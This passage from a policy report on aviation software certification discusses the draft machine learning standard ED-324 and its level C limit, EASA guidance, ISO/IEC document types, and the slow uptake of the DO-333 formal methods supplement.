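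The main gap is that a computer derives the detailed design from data, so engineers cannot trace it to the requirements as DO-178C calls for. The analysis also helped the committee see that it could keep the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. Its draft keeps them and adds a layer for machine learning between the system and the software or hardware.

A 25-page taxonomy, also called *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), followed in December 2024 but contains no objectives. By then the committee had been drafting the standard for years. SAE Update (2024) reports that about 40 members met in Brazil in December 2023, with more than 100 others online, to work on draft 5B. It also reports that the committee had made progress in resolving conflicting views.

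Many disagreements remained. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports that the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a later draft to public comment that August.

The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming to publish at the end of that year. In August, the committee told the FAA that it expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

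The restricted first edition has already taken longer than DO-178C, which its committee finished in six years and eight months, so a narrow scope does not guarantee a quick standard. But it may have made any agreement possible. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the members have not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

### What the first edition leaves out

The table shows the restrictions in the August 2025 draft, the likely reason for each, and the related documents on EUROCAE's list in October 2026.

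| Restriction | Reason | Next document |
|---|---|---|
| No use above DAL C | Keeps a new technology away from the most serious failures | None listed |
| Supervised learning only | Engineers understand it best | Gap analysis on reinforcement learning, June 2027 |
| No learning in service | The model would change after approval | None listed |
| No guidance on information security | The subgroup started only in 2025 | Report on concerns, December 2026 |
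| No guidance on human factors | The subgroup was still identifying the concerns | Report on concerns, December 2026 |

Developers still carry out the usual aircraft safety assessment. If it assigns the machine learning component a level above C, they cannot use the standard. Ground systems for air traffic management have equivalent limits.

A limit on the assurance level only partly limits harm. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a catastrophic failure leads to level A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C in many small ones. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still use the standard for a network whose failure could kill everyone on board a light aircraft. This may be acceptable, since aviation tolerates more risk in small aircraft, but the committee should make that choice openly. If it wants to exclude fatal failures, it should define the limit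 by the severity of the failure.

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers, so engineers can test it on more examples of the same kind. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, and there may be no list of right answers to check it against. The Boeing collision avoidance network in which Marabou found faults learned by reinforcement, so the first edition would not cover it.

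The ban on learning in service exists because the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not. A model that kept learning would soon differ from the one the developer tested.

Leaving out security and human factors does not reduce risk in the same way. Someone could tamper with the input to a level C network, and a pilot could trust its advice too much. Developers will need to use documents other than ED-324 to produce evidence on both. EUROCAE already has general standards on aircraft security, and EASA's proposed AI rules cover human factors. The committee should tell developers which documents to use in the meantime, or some will assume that following ED-324 is enough.

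### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw software development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side as they check each stage. ED-324 adds a second V for the learning process, making a W.

Suppose a company develops a network that estimates the distance to the runway from a camera image. The pilot uses the estimate to cross-check other instruments, and the safety assessment puts the function at level C.

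In the first V, the company specifies how accurate the network must be and in which conditions, perhaps daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. It then collects images labelled with the true distance, and must check that the labels are correct and that the images cover all the specified conditions. If none of them shows a wet runway, the company must collect some that do or exclude wet runways from the approved use. It trains the network on some of the images and measures the error on others kept separate.

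In the second V, programmers turn the trained network into software for the aircraft's computer. That computer may store numbers less precisely than the one used for training, so the company has to show that the network still performs as well. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to check this after integrating the network into the larger system, because checking each piece of software or hardware by itself is not enough.

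The draft treats the model and the data processing it needs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. This is sensible because a program that crops the camera image badly could cause a wrong estimate even if the network were perfect.

The work in the first V is the core of what EASA and the committee call learning assurance. It should give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform as required on new data. EASA argues that the hardest part is guaranteeing adequate performance on data the model has never seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). The committee has also considered how developers can use formal methods in this process, a topic Cofer discussed in a EUROCAE video (2025).

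### What the FAA wants to know about the finished model

A developer could follow every step of the draft and still produce a poor model, so the FAA wants more evidence about the result. The agency has described six characteristics it wants applicants to use when they write requirements and present evidence. The table's explanations follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and its examples apply the characteristics to the runway network.

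| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data used for modelling | Estimates are within 20 metres of the recorded distances |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its intended conditions | What it reports when there is no runway in the image |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | The average error on new approaches is 30 metres |
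| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The true distance is within 60 metres of the estimate in 95% of cases |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | A slightly brighter image moves the estimate by 5 metres |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | There are images for every distance and light level in the approved range |

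These measures would make it easier to compare two networks for the same job. They would also give developers a use for local robustness proofs, which bound a network's sensitivity around chosen inputs.

But the numbers are only as reliable as the test data. Suppose the runway network has an average error of 30 metres on 10,000 test images, all from clear mornings. That result is little evidence of how the network performs on hazy evenings, and a regulator might discover the problem only from records of how the company collected the images. Data completeness, the sixth of the FAA's characteristics, depends partly on such records.

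The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In their presentation to the FAA, SAE and EUROCAE called the draft performance-based and said system requirements would guide both performance and data quality. The committee could go further and require every developer to report all six characteristics for the model as installed, against pass marks fixed before the final tests. The process evidence would show whether to trust those figures. The pass marks would have to vary by product, because a 30-metre error matters more near the runway than far from it.

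### EASA's provisional guidance and proposed rules

EASA accepts much of the draft's approach, and both use the W-shaped process and learning assurance. EASA is more worried about timing, because it needs the standard for its own rulemaking under the EU AI Act. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, and to draw on several real uses and on experience from certification projects.

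The last condition may be hard to meet on time. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish a separate document of use cases in the second quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's list now gives June 2027, about six months after the standard's target date. The committee can still use the examples while drafting, but developers may have to apply the first edition without seeing them.

EASA has issued provisional guidance without waiting for the committee. Its concept papers contain objectives and "anticipated" means of compliance, which are those the agency expects to accept. An applicant can use them now if EASA agrees through a special condition or a certification review item for that product. EASA plans to turn the guidance into general rules and formally acceptable means of compliance.

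The papers' scope has widened in stages, from AI that assists people to AI that takes decisions under human oversight. The third issue, from 3 June 2026, would extend it to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. EASA (2026) invited comments on this issue until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper under its current roadmap, but still lists it as proposed on its consultation page.

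These stages measure how much a person is involved, but the development assurance level depends largely on how bad a failure would be. A system that only advises the pilot could still contribute to a serious accident if the pilot followed bad advice. A committee that uses human involvement to limit risk should therefore keep a separate limit on the consequences of failure.

Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on the MLEAP project, looking for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. They studied whether models generalise to new data, whether datasets are complete and representative, and whether models are robust. EASA managed the project with EU research money, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* announcement.

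EASA's formal rules are still at the proposal stage. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One aim, quoted in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), is to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

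NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft of ED-324, which the committee was still revising in response to comments. Regulators and committees sometimes have to work in parallel, but the final standard may differ from the draft people had in mind when they commented on the rules. EASA should check the published text before recognising the standard and name the exact edition it accepts.

### Experience at low risk may not transfer upwards

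Critics of a risk limit can argue that years of success at level C will reveal little about levels A and B, and they are largely right about the rate of failure.

FAA guidance for large airplanes allows a major failure, the kind associated with level C, no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion. Both figures apply to whole systems, and engineers do not normally assign failure rates to software. But a machine learning model often gets some share of its inputs wrong, so its error rate matters.

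Suppose 100 aircraft each use a network for 3,000 hours in a year without a failure. These 300,000 hours are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the network fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take the same fleet 10,000 years of flying without a failure. The calculation also assumes that future flights resemble past ones.

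Failures can also go unnoticed in low-risk uses. If the runway network gives a strange estimate, the pilot may ignore it and not report it. EASA's guidance asks for data recording to support safety monitoring and accident investigation. Developers could use the same records to look for errors nobody noticed, in this case by comparing each estimate with the aircraft's satellite position. Without such records, a long period without complaints is weak evidence, even for level C.

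Other experience transfers better. Developers learn how to collect and label data, and how to move a model to an aircraft computer without changing its behaviour. Regulators learn which records are informative and train more people to judge them. This helps with two of the four gaps that make a technique immature, the lack of an agreed procedure and the shortage of assessors. But developers and regulators still don't learn how often the technique passes a model with a rare but fatal fault.

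A case for higher levels will therefore need a different kind of evidence. For small networks, this might be a proof that covers the whole range of inputs. It might also come from run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor steps in if the model's output becomes unsafe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, examined this method and still found uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. Developers can also run a model in the background on real flights, where it makes predictions but controls nothing. This would provide realistic data without the risk, but could not provide a billion hours of data.

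Limiting a technique to lower-risk uses is most useful when people can learn its reliability only from samples and experience, and Airbus's proofs did not need such a limit.

### Temporary limits can last for decades

The limits in a first edition may also outlast the reasons for them, because aviation standards change slowly. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a revision of the 2011 supplement on model-based development should appear in 2030, and a revision of the main standard for airborne electronic hardware, published in 2000, should appear in 2028. If ED-324 took as long to revise as the supplement, its level C limit would last until about 2045.

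The committee has promised a second edition that covers more learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning. It has not promised to raise the level C limit, and EUROCAE lists no document on levels A and B. EASA widened the guidance in its concept papers within a few years, but mainly by adding new techniques and more autonomous systems. EASA says it will reconsider its exclusion of levels A and B as assurance techniques improve, but it gives no date.

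Companies with more critical products still need case-by-case approval while the limit lasts, so they have a reason to argue that their product belongs at level C. EASA rules out one such argument by refusing to lower a network's level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The committee should keep level A out until someone can produce adequate evidence for it, however long that takes. The danger is that the limit stays because nobody has the job of reviewing it, or because companies already selling level C products see no benefit in reopening the standard.

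The committee can reduce this danger by publishing a list, with the first edition, of the evidence that would justify a move to level B. The list might include recorded service experience, trials with deliberately inserted faults, and results from at least two pilot projects at the higher level. Regulators would have to approve those pilots individually, since the standard would not cover them.

The committee should also set a review date, perhaps three years after publication, and name a group to collect the evidence. The group may recommend a lower limit if level C products turn out worse than expected. If there is too little evidence to decide, the committee can keep the limit, explain what is missing and set another date.

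## Choose the kind of document and reach consensus on it

A committee that has agreed on the conditions, credit and limits for a technique still has to choose what kind of document to put them in. The choice affects who has to follow the text, how many members must vote for it and how easily the committee can change it later. Aviation chose supplements, other industries use tables of recommended techniques, and the UK Ministry of Defence once made formal methods compulsory.

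### Why the DO-178C committee wrote supplements

RTCA and EUROCAE approved SC-205/WG-71, the joint committee for DO-178C, in December 2004. According to Pothon, the committee had to address new techniques while keeping the standard's objectives independent of any technology and compatible with DO-178B. Adding every technique to the core text was impractical, so the committee gave three of them their own supplements.

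Using a supplement keeps the core text stable. A company that writes its code by hand and tests it in the usual way doesn't need to read DO-333, the formal methods supplement, because the extra objectives apply only to developers who use formal methods for certification credit. A later committee can also revise or add a supplement without reopening the rest, although EUROCAE's timetable shows that even this can take nearly two decades.

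The committee wrote DO-330 as an independent document rather than a supplement because tool qualification needed a complete set of rules that other industries could also use. The committee also wanted to merge the standard for ground systems into DO-178C, but RTCA and EUROCAE refused, partly because some companies worried about projects already under way.

Seven subgroups, including one for each supplement, drafted the text, and the full committee had to accept it in plenary meetings. The plenary limited what the specialists could include. For example, its members would not accept simulation as a general replacement for tests of the executable code.

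Regulators took part throughout. FAA and EASA staff helped write the formal methods supplement, and under its terms the committee had to coordinate with the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators' software specialists. One aim was to combine into a single agreed text positions that regulators had taken in separate papers, orders and certification review items.

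The committee planned to write down the reason for each DO-178B objective early on, but finished too late to use the text in its own debates. Pothon thinks the text would have helped resolve some of them. A committee should write down the reasons for its existing objectives before it discusses which checks a new technique may replace.

### Tables that recommend techniques

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades risk by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Its software part has tables showing how strongly the standard recommends each technique at each level. Formal proof, for instance, has no recommendation at level 1, is recommended at levels 2 and 3, and is highly recommended at level 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

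A table is easy to use because a small company can see what assessors expect, and a committee can add a technique by adding a row. Tables are also common. The draft of TS 42119-3 that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for a vote lists the railway standard EN 50128 and the car standard ISO 26262, alongside IEC 61508, as standards that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems.

A row in a table grades a technique by name, but the quality of the evidence depends on how engineers use the technique. With the elevator function from earlier, an engineer could prove the 20-degree limit and tick the box for formal proof, even though that limit is too weak a requirement by itself. DO-333's completeness check would catch this. A table can refer to such conditions, but then the conditions determine whether the evidence is good enough, and the committee still has to write them.

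Tables therefore suit techniques that assessors already know how to judge. Listing an immature technique as "recommended" gives developers a reason to use it but doesn't give assessors a way to judge whether it was used well.

### A mandate that did not last

The UK Ministry of Defence went much further in 1991, before DO-178B was published. Its interim Defence Standard 00-55 required contractors to use formal methods for safety-critical software, and the 1997 edition kept that requirement for the most critical software.

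In 2004 the ministry moved to a new issue of a different standard, 00-56. It called for a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use. Contractors could choose their techniques as long as they could defend them. The ministry later reused the number 00-55 for a standard that lets contractors build on recognised civil standards and does not restore the general duty to use formal methods.

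The mandate seems to have ended for several reasons. In the early 1990s few engineers had the training and few tools could handle large programs, so contractors objected to the cost. The ministry also wanted to buy equipment developed to civil standards, whose makers had never had to use formal methods. And a customer who dictates the method takes on some of the responsibility if it fails, which the ministry preferred to leave with the contractor.

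A mandate creates a market for tools and a reason to train people faster than voluntary credit does. But it also bars anyone from showing that another technique works better, which is the comparison a committee most needs. Even sound proof, the strongest technique in this field, was a poor candidate for a mandate in 1991, and an AI verification technique with an unknown miss rate would be a worse one.

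### ISO and IEC document types

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, which differ in what they may contain and how many votes they need. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the rules, and its current edition took effect on 5 October 2026. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, cast the votes. Those that commit to taking part in a committee's work are its participating members.

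The table shows how many of 30 votes each type needs, if only participating members vote and none abstains.

| Document | What it may contain | Votes needed to publish | Out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information only, without even recommendations | Simple majority | 16 |
| Publicly available specification | Requirements, where the market needs them urgently | Simple majority | 16 |
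| Technical specification | Requirements, often on a subject still under development | Two-thirds | 20 |
| International standard | Requirements | Two-thirds, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 23 |

An international standard normally has to pass this test twice, in a 12-week vote on a draft and a six-week vote on the final text. It can skip the second vote if the first leads to no technical changes.

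A technical report lets a committee publish what it knows without requiring anyone to act on it. For example, ISO/IEC TR 42106 (2026) examines whether benchmarking AI systems differently according to their complexity and use is feasible. A technical specification can set requirements, but competing specifications may coexist if they do not conflict with an international standard. Having competing specifications is useful when nobody knows yet which of two procedures is better.

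A document's type is a poor guide to how demanding its requirements are. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on proofs about neural networks, is a full international standard, but it lets each user choose the size of the disturbance and the pass mark. A regulator should read a standard's clauses before giving credit for compliance with it, even if many countries voted for it.

Every document now has a stability date, and users can expect the document to stay the same until then. For the first edition of a report, technical specification or international standard, that date can be at most five years away. The committee must then confirm, revise or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, so a text could go unchanged for 17 years with only one review, almost as long as DO-178B did. A publicly available specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into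 another type of document or ISO and IEC withdraw it. ISO (2026) told its committees that the new review system will apply from May 2027.

The rules also limit drafting time. A project has 36 months to reach its final vote, and only an international standard can get an extension, of up to 12 months. The DO-178C committee took 80 months, so it would have lost its project under these rules. A deadline like this may push a committee to settle for a lighter document, which the rules encourage when technical disputes drag on, or to leave out hard parts such as pass marks.

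Time spent on trials between laboratories does not count towards the limit. This exception matters a great deal for immature techniques because it lets a committee have several teams apply the draft procedure to the same system and compare their answers without using up the time allowed. Such a trial is the most direct way to find out whether the procedure is clear enough to publish.

### The slow progress of TS 42119-3

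ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation of AI systems, which it groups as "verification and validation analysis". ISO/IEC listed it as a proposal in July 2022, then numbered TS 17847 (ISO/IEC, 2022), and registered the project that November. Voting on the draft opened 32 months later and ran from 18 July to 12 September 2025. The draft went back to the committee in October.

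The public record contains no reason. Under the current rules, the draft probably either failed to get two-thirds of the votes or passed but commenters called for technical changes, which require another vote. The draft also contained slips, such as three wrong clause numbers in the introduction, but a committee can correct those without another vote.

On 6 February, ISO/IEC (2026) registered a redraft for formal approval. ISO still lists it at that stage, with no published edition. The process went more smoothly for its sister document, TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025.

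Unlike DO-333, the 2025 draft does not set out which tests a developer could replace with a proof. It describes approaches, offers guidance on choosing and using them, and presents verification and validation analysis as a complement to testing. If it were published, a regulator could use it as a shared vocabulary and a reading list, but would still have to decide on credit case by case.

The choice of document type was reasonable, because guidance usually includes recommendations and a technical report is not allowed to contain any. The scope is harder to defend. Formal methods, driving simulators and explainability measures are at very different stages of maturity, and a dispute about one holds up the rest when they share a document. It is unknown whether this happened in 2025. The DO-178C committee avoided the risk by separating its techniques, and an ISO committee can do much the same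 by giving each technique its own part in a series.

### Who writes the text

Experts in working groups draft the documents that national bodies vote on. ISO/IEC (2025) assigned TS 42119-3 to a joint group from the subcommittees on AI and on software engineering. Most experts need an employer to pay for their time, and the companies with the strongest reason to pay are those that sell the tools or will have to pass the tests.

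People with a commercial interest in a technique are often the ones who know most about it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee, listed its project editors in slides from 2024. The editor for the third part of its series on neural network robustness was Arnault Ioualalen, a founder of Numalis, which sells software for checking neural networks. His background made him a natural choice, and nothing suggests that he favoured his company. But the slides leave out most editors' employers, so readers cannot tell from them which editors had a commercial interest.

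A draft standard can favor a vendor without naming its product. Suppose the draft requires robustness results to include a kind of certificate that only one company's tool produces. Competitors must then copy the format or lose customers, even if their results are just as reliable.

ISO and IEC have some protection against this. Anyone involved in drafting must disclose relevant patents they know of, and the owner is asked to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard can still create dependence on one supplier, because in exceptional cases it may rely on patented material even when there is no other way to comply. Outside organisations that join a committee must be non-profit and cannot vote, but trade associations can qualify, and a large company can send people to the committees that advise several national bodies.

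Consensus requires a committee to hear objections, but it doesn't give opponents a veto. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as such opposition, and they can proceed without resolving it. A participating member may appeal, including on safety grounds, but a researcher or consumer group has to persuade a national body to appeal.

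Meetings are also closed to the press, and participants may not comment publicly on what others said. This probably helps people to compromise, but it makes vendor influence hard to see from outside. A committee working on an immature technique should add some rules of its own:

- Publish each drafter's employer and say whether it sells tools or services for the technique.
- Before accepting a clause, have two unrelated tools or teams show that they can meet it.
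- Choose an editor who does not sell the technique, and let vendors advise.
- Invite regulators to the drafting meetings, since they will have to judge the evidence.

The second rule may be too strict when only one good tool exists. In that case the committee can describe the tool in a technical report and wait for a competing tool, or write the clause to specify what the result must establish, as DO-333 does for compilation.

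### A form for each stage

The right kind of document depends mainly on which of the four gaps remain: the unknown miss rate, the unclear scope, the lack of an agreed procedure and the shortage of assessors. The first two review periods below are shorter than the maximum that ISO and IEC allow, because AI techniques change faster than most things that standards cover.

| What people know about the technique | Suitable document | First review |
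|---|---|---|
| Competent teams still apply it differently | Technical report on the trials so far | 2 years |
| Teams get comparable results, but nobody knows how many faults it misses | Publicly available or technical specification that requires full reporting and lets developers drop no existing check | 3 years |
| A soundness argument or measured miss rate covers a defined kind of product, and several pilots have succeeded | Supplement, or a separate part of an international standard, that names the checks it may replace | 5 years |
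| Assessors have judged it routinely for years | The same document, perhaps with an entry in a table of recommended techniques | Up to 12 years |

For the second stage, a publicly available specification has the advantage of expiring if nobody acts, but it is also the easiest type of document for a vendor to exploit. The chair alone can decide to put an outside organisation's existing document to a vote, and a simple majority is enough to publish it. A committee should therefore use this type only for text that its own working group has drafted or thoroughly checked.

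Frequent reviews take up volunteers' time, and companies need rules that stay the same long enough to build a product. Amendments can reduce both problems, because they let a committee raise a risk limit or correct a threshold while the rest of the document stays closed to comment. The committee should start collecting evidence before the review date, because a revision can take three years, and waiting may leave a text it no longer trusts in force for twice as long as planned.

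## Find out whether the new route is used

NASA points out that under DO-333, the formal methods supplement, companies no longer had to justify formal methods as an alternative to the usual approach. Few companies seem to have taken advantage of this at first. In February 2017, five years after the supplement's adoption, Moy reported that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it.

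### What is known about use since 2011

Moy attributed this largely to a lack of general agreement on how to apply DO-333, despite the committee's efforts to explain it. He had a commercial reason to favour this explanation, because his article then presents a procedure for using his company's product, SPARK. But his explanation fits the doubts Joyce raised in 2011 about what evidence an authority would accept.

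Five years was also a short time for the supplement to gain users. The FAA did not recognise DO-178C and its supplements until July 2013, and it still let companies with established DO-178B processes keep using those processes. A company that started work on a new flight computer in late 2013 could easily have still been waiting for approval in early 2017. The lack of known users was therefore weak evidence that the supplement had failed, though it was a good reason to investigate.

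Companies have used proof since then. By 2019, for example, Airbus was proving most of its C functions instead of testing them, which is the kind of replacement DO-333 covers. It is much harder to say how many companies have claimed credit under the supplement, because neither the FAA nor EASA publishes a count. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed professionals in Europe and North America and found increased intent to use formal methods. But they asked about formal methods in general, and some respondents will not have followed through.

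### NASA pays for worked examples

When DO-333 came out, NASA expected companies to need more guidance than it contained. In 2012 the agency's Langley Research Center commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins wrote most of the report, published in 2014.

Cofer and Miller's example is a dual-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual flight path with the intended one and calculates the pitch and roll needed to correct any difference. It has two copies, or channels, so that one can take over from the other. They applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to different aspects of the system, and focused on the evidence an applicant could submit for DO-178C's verification objectives.

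A simplified version shows why the three methods suit different objectives. Suppose exactly one channel must be in control at all times, and the pilot can press a button to swap them. The channel in control gives it up at once and sends a message, and the other takes over when the message arrives. A model checker would soon find a moment when the message is in transit and neither channel is in control. The engineers must then decide whether to change the design or the requirement. If a short gap is harmless, they could require only that both channels are never in control together, which this design satisfies.

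That result would count towards an objective that the design complies with its requirements. A theorem prover could extend it to messages that take any length of time to arrive. Neither result would reveal an arithmetic overflow in the C code. Abstract interpretation could rule one out, which would count towards an objective that the source code is accurate.

Moy warns that abstract interpretation, like model checking, may never finish on a large model. Theorem proving avoids this but takes more human effort.

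The NASA report was not meant to represent a complete certification effort. Applicants can learn from it what to submit, but not what an authority would reject.

Moy's procedure for SPARK is more specific about objectives. He argues that low-level requirements written in SPARK's notation meet the objectives on accuracy, consistency, verifiability and conformance to standards. The analysis also covers six objectives for the source code and, if the proved properties still hold after compilation, two for the executable code. Moy does not list the objective that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, so developers must show this compliance another way.

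Applicants also had few examples of how to qualify the tools. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, and that the FAA encouraged NASA to find out whether qualifying them was feasible. In a related project, researchers simulated the qualification of a model checker, Kind 2, and NASA published the results to help applicants and authorities.

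### A survey of barriers in American aerospace

The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for a survey of what was keeping companies from using formal methods. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) describes interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, Honeywell, NASA and the FAA: 14 experts, nine novices, five users and three managers of users. The interviewers asked an open question about barriers and sorted the 120 answers into categories. The counts in the table come from *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, a poster about the same interviews.

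| Category | Comments | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | People need general education on formal methods (7) |
| Tools | 20 | Tools are not user-friendly (5) |
| Industrial environment | 16 | Analysis takes too long for the project schedule (3) |
| Engineering | 11 | Requirements are uncertain (4) |
| Certification | 11 | Formal methods earn no certification credit (4) |
| Misconceptions | 11 | People are sceptical (3), or see too much theory and too little application (3) |
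| Scalability | 10 | There is no good way to scale the approach up (7) |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing (7) |
| Cost | 6 | Analysis is too expensive or too risky (5) |

The ranking depends partly on how the interviewers sorted the comments. For example, they counted three comments as education that were about training people to judge formal evidence for certification. Counting these as certification instead would raise that category to 14 comments and lower education to 24.

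The sample was also narrow. Davis's team chose people with a known interest in formal methods, so the survey left out companies that had never considered them. Eleven of the 31 worked for Rockwell Collins, which carried out the survey, and only one worked for the FAA. The team had its results by April 2013, three months before the FAA recognised the supplements, so the complaint about certification credit was reasonable at the time. But it cannot explain why companies were not claiming credit in 2017.

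Even so, 18 of the 31 said that their organisation's use of formal methods had increased over the previous five years, and only two said it had decreased. The survey counted static code analysis as a formal method, and many companies use it simply to find bugs. Companies can therefore increase their use of formal tools without asking a regulator for credit.

### Why companies might not claim credit

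Lack of training has the most support in the survey, where 20 people made 27 comments on education. The problem is probably worst for smaller companies. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) tried a proof tool for C on requirements from an avionics project to find out whether a small or medium-sized company could use it. The criteria included a notation that engineers could use without a PhD in formal logic and a learning curve that was at most moderate. The study left out DO-333's rules on soundness, coverage and tool qualification, so even if the tool had met every criterion, a company would still have had most of the certification work to do.

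The tools are a separate obstacle. Three of the five people who complained that tools were not user-friendly mentioned no other barrier, so fixing that might have been enough for them. Davis reports that tools had become much more powerful over the previous five to ten years, but nobody was funding work on their outdated interfaces or on connecting the tools to each other.

The survey has less direct evidence on the cost of running tests as well as proofs. Only six comments were about cost, and none of the published ones mentions duplicate testing. But seven people said that decision makers saw no advantage in proofs over testing, as one would expect if a company had to pay for both. The Dassault pilot is stronger evidence for this explanation, because it saved the company nothing on the first release.

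Some interviewees said certification authorities did not know formal methods or their benefits, and three said the authorities were reluctant to change. The survey included only one person from the FAA, so it barely represents the authorities' own views. By 2017, according to Moy, authorities in the United States and Europe looked favourably on applicants who used these methods. But a local assessor may still not know how to judge a proof, even if headquarters favours the methods.

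Unclear guidance can make both project teams and authorities cautious. DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware, lists formal verification as suitable for its two most critical levels. Yet Verification Academy's *Understanding Formal Methods for Use in DO-254 Programs*, a page from a tool vendor, calls the relevant appendix extremely difficult to understand. It reports that project teams fear formal verification will bring more scrutiny and that authorities are uneasy about the method. Moy's complaint about DO-333 may describe the same problem.

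Companies may also use the supplement without mentioning it. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, an account of trials at Rockwell Collins, explains that companies have less need than researchers to publicise such work. Some of it also goes by other names, such as model-based development. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "acknowledged" in Moy's report, but they don't show how much use goes unreported.

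Training, tool qualification and the first discussions with an authority cost money before a company saves anything. Airbus could spread these costs over several aircraft and many years. A company with one small product may never recover them, even if DO-333 is clear and the authority is helpful. This seems the best explanation for slow uptake among smaller companies, although nobody has measured it.

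### Publish examples and give users a way to correct the text

A standards body should publish worked examples with the standard. NASA's examples for DO-333 appeared more than two years after the standard, and the use cases for the aviation machine learning standard are also due after it is published. A good example would include the regulator's comments, an argument the regulator would refuse, and why. The body should budget for this work, since it cannot count on a government agency to pay.

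RTCA and EUROCAE already have a user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which shares lessons from DO-178C and its supplements, answers questions and records errors. It has no authority to change the documents, and its papers do not count as guidance, though a future committee may choose to consider them.

The group's slow correction of one error shows the weakness of this arrangement. Two tables in DO-333 indicate that the process for dealing with the certification authority is the same as in the core standards, but DO-333 changes what the developer's certification plan must contain. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1033 Missing references in DO-333/ED-216* (2022) points out the missing references nearly 11 years after DO-333 was published. The error is small, and the delay may mean only that few people were using those tables.

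A user group should be able to report confirmed errors to the standards body and get a decision within a fixed time, perhaps six months. The body could then issue a short amendment without reopening the whole document. Regulators should belong to the group too, because users mostly want to know what an authority will accept.

### Count the claims made and refused

Regulators should publish how many applicants claim credit under a new standard each year and what happens to those claims. This should not take much work, because an applicant who uses DO-333 has to describe the formal methods in the certification plan. The count should include claims that applicants drop after talking to the authority, since a company may give up before a formal refusal. It should also include serious enquiries that never become claims.

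The pattern would help a committee to choose between the explanations.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Few enquiries and few claims | Companies lack training or expect no saving | Offer courses and publish cost data |
| Many enquiries but few claims | The procedure is unclear or the tools are hard to qualify | Publish more examples |
| Many claims refused or dropped | Applicants or assessors misunderstand the conditions | Publish the reasons and train both groups |
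| Many claims accepted but no publicity | Companies are keeping successful use private | Publish the total and leave the standard alone |

When there are only a few claims, readers could guess which company made them, so regulators could combine the American and European figures, or publish the total immediately and the details later. The committee should also interview companies that considered the technique and decided against it. Their reasons may differ from those in the 2013 survey.

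### Collect faults and set rules for withdrawing credit

Once a technique has earned credit, developers should have to report any new fault of the kind that the check it replaced was supposed to find, because waiting for accidents would take far too long. They should also report assumptions that turn out to be false, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the proof about the elevator function assumes that both inputs stay between −1,000 and 1,000, and flight records show an input of 1,500. The sum still fits in 32 bits, so the function works, but its proof no longer covers every input it receives.

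The fault reports are much more useful alongside the count of claims. Three missed faults would be alarming if five products had used the technique, but much less so if 500 had.

Only regulators can withdraw credit, so they also need rules for doing so. The scope of a withdrawal should depend on its cause. If one developer made a false assumption, only that developer's product is in doubt. A bug in a proof tool affects every product that relied on that version, so the regulator should stop accepting that version's results until each developer has run a corrected version or shown that the bug could not have affected the proof. If the method itself is found to be unsound, the standards body should amend the standard, and the regulator should accept no new claims based on the method in the meantime.

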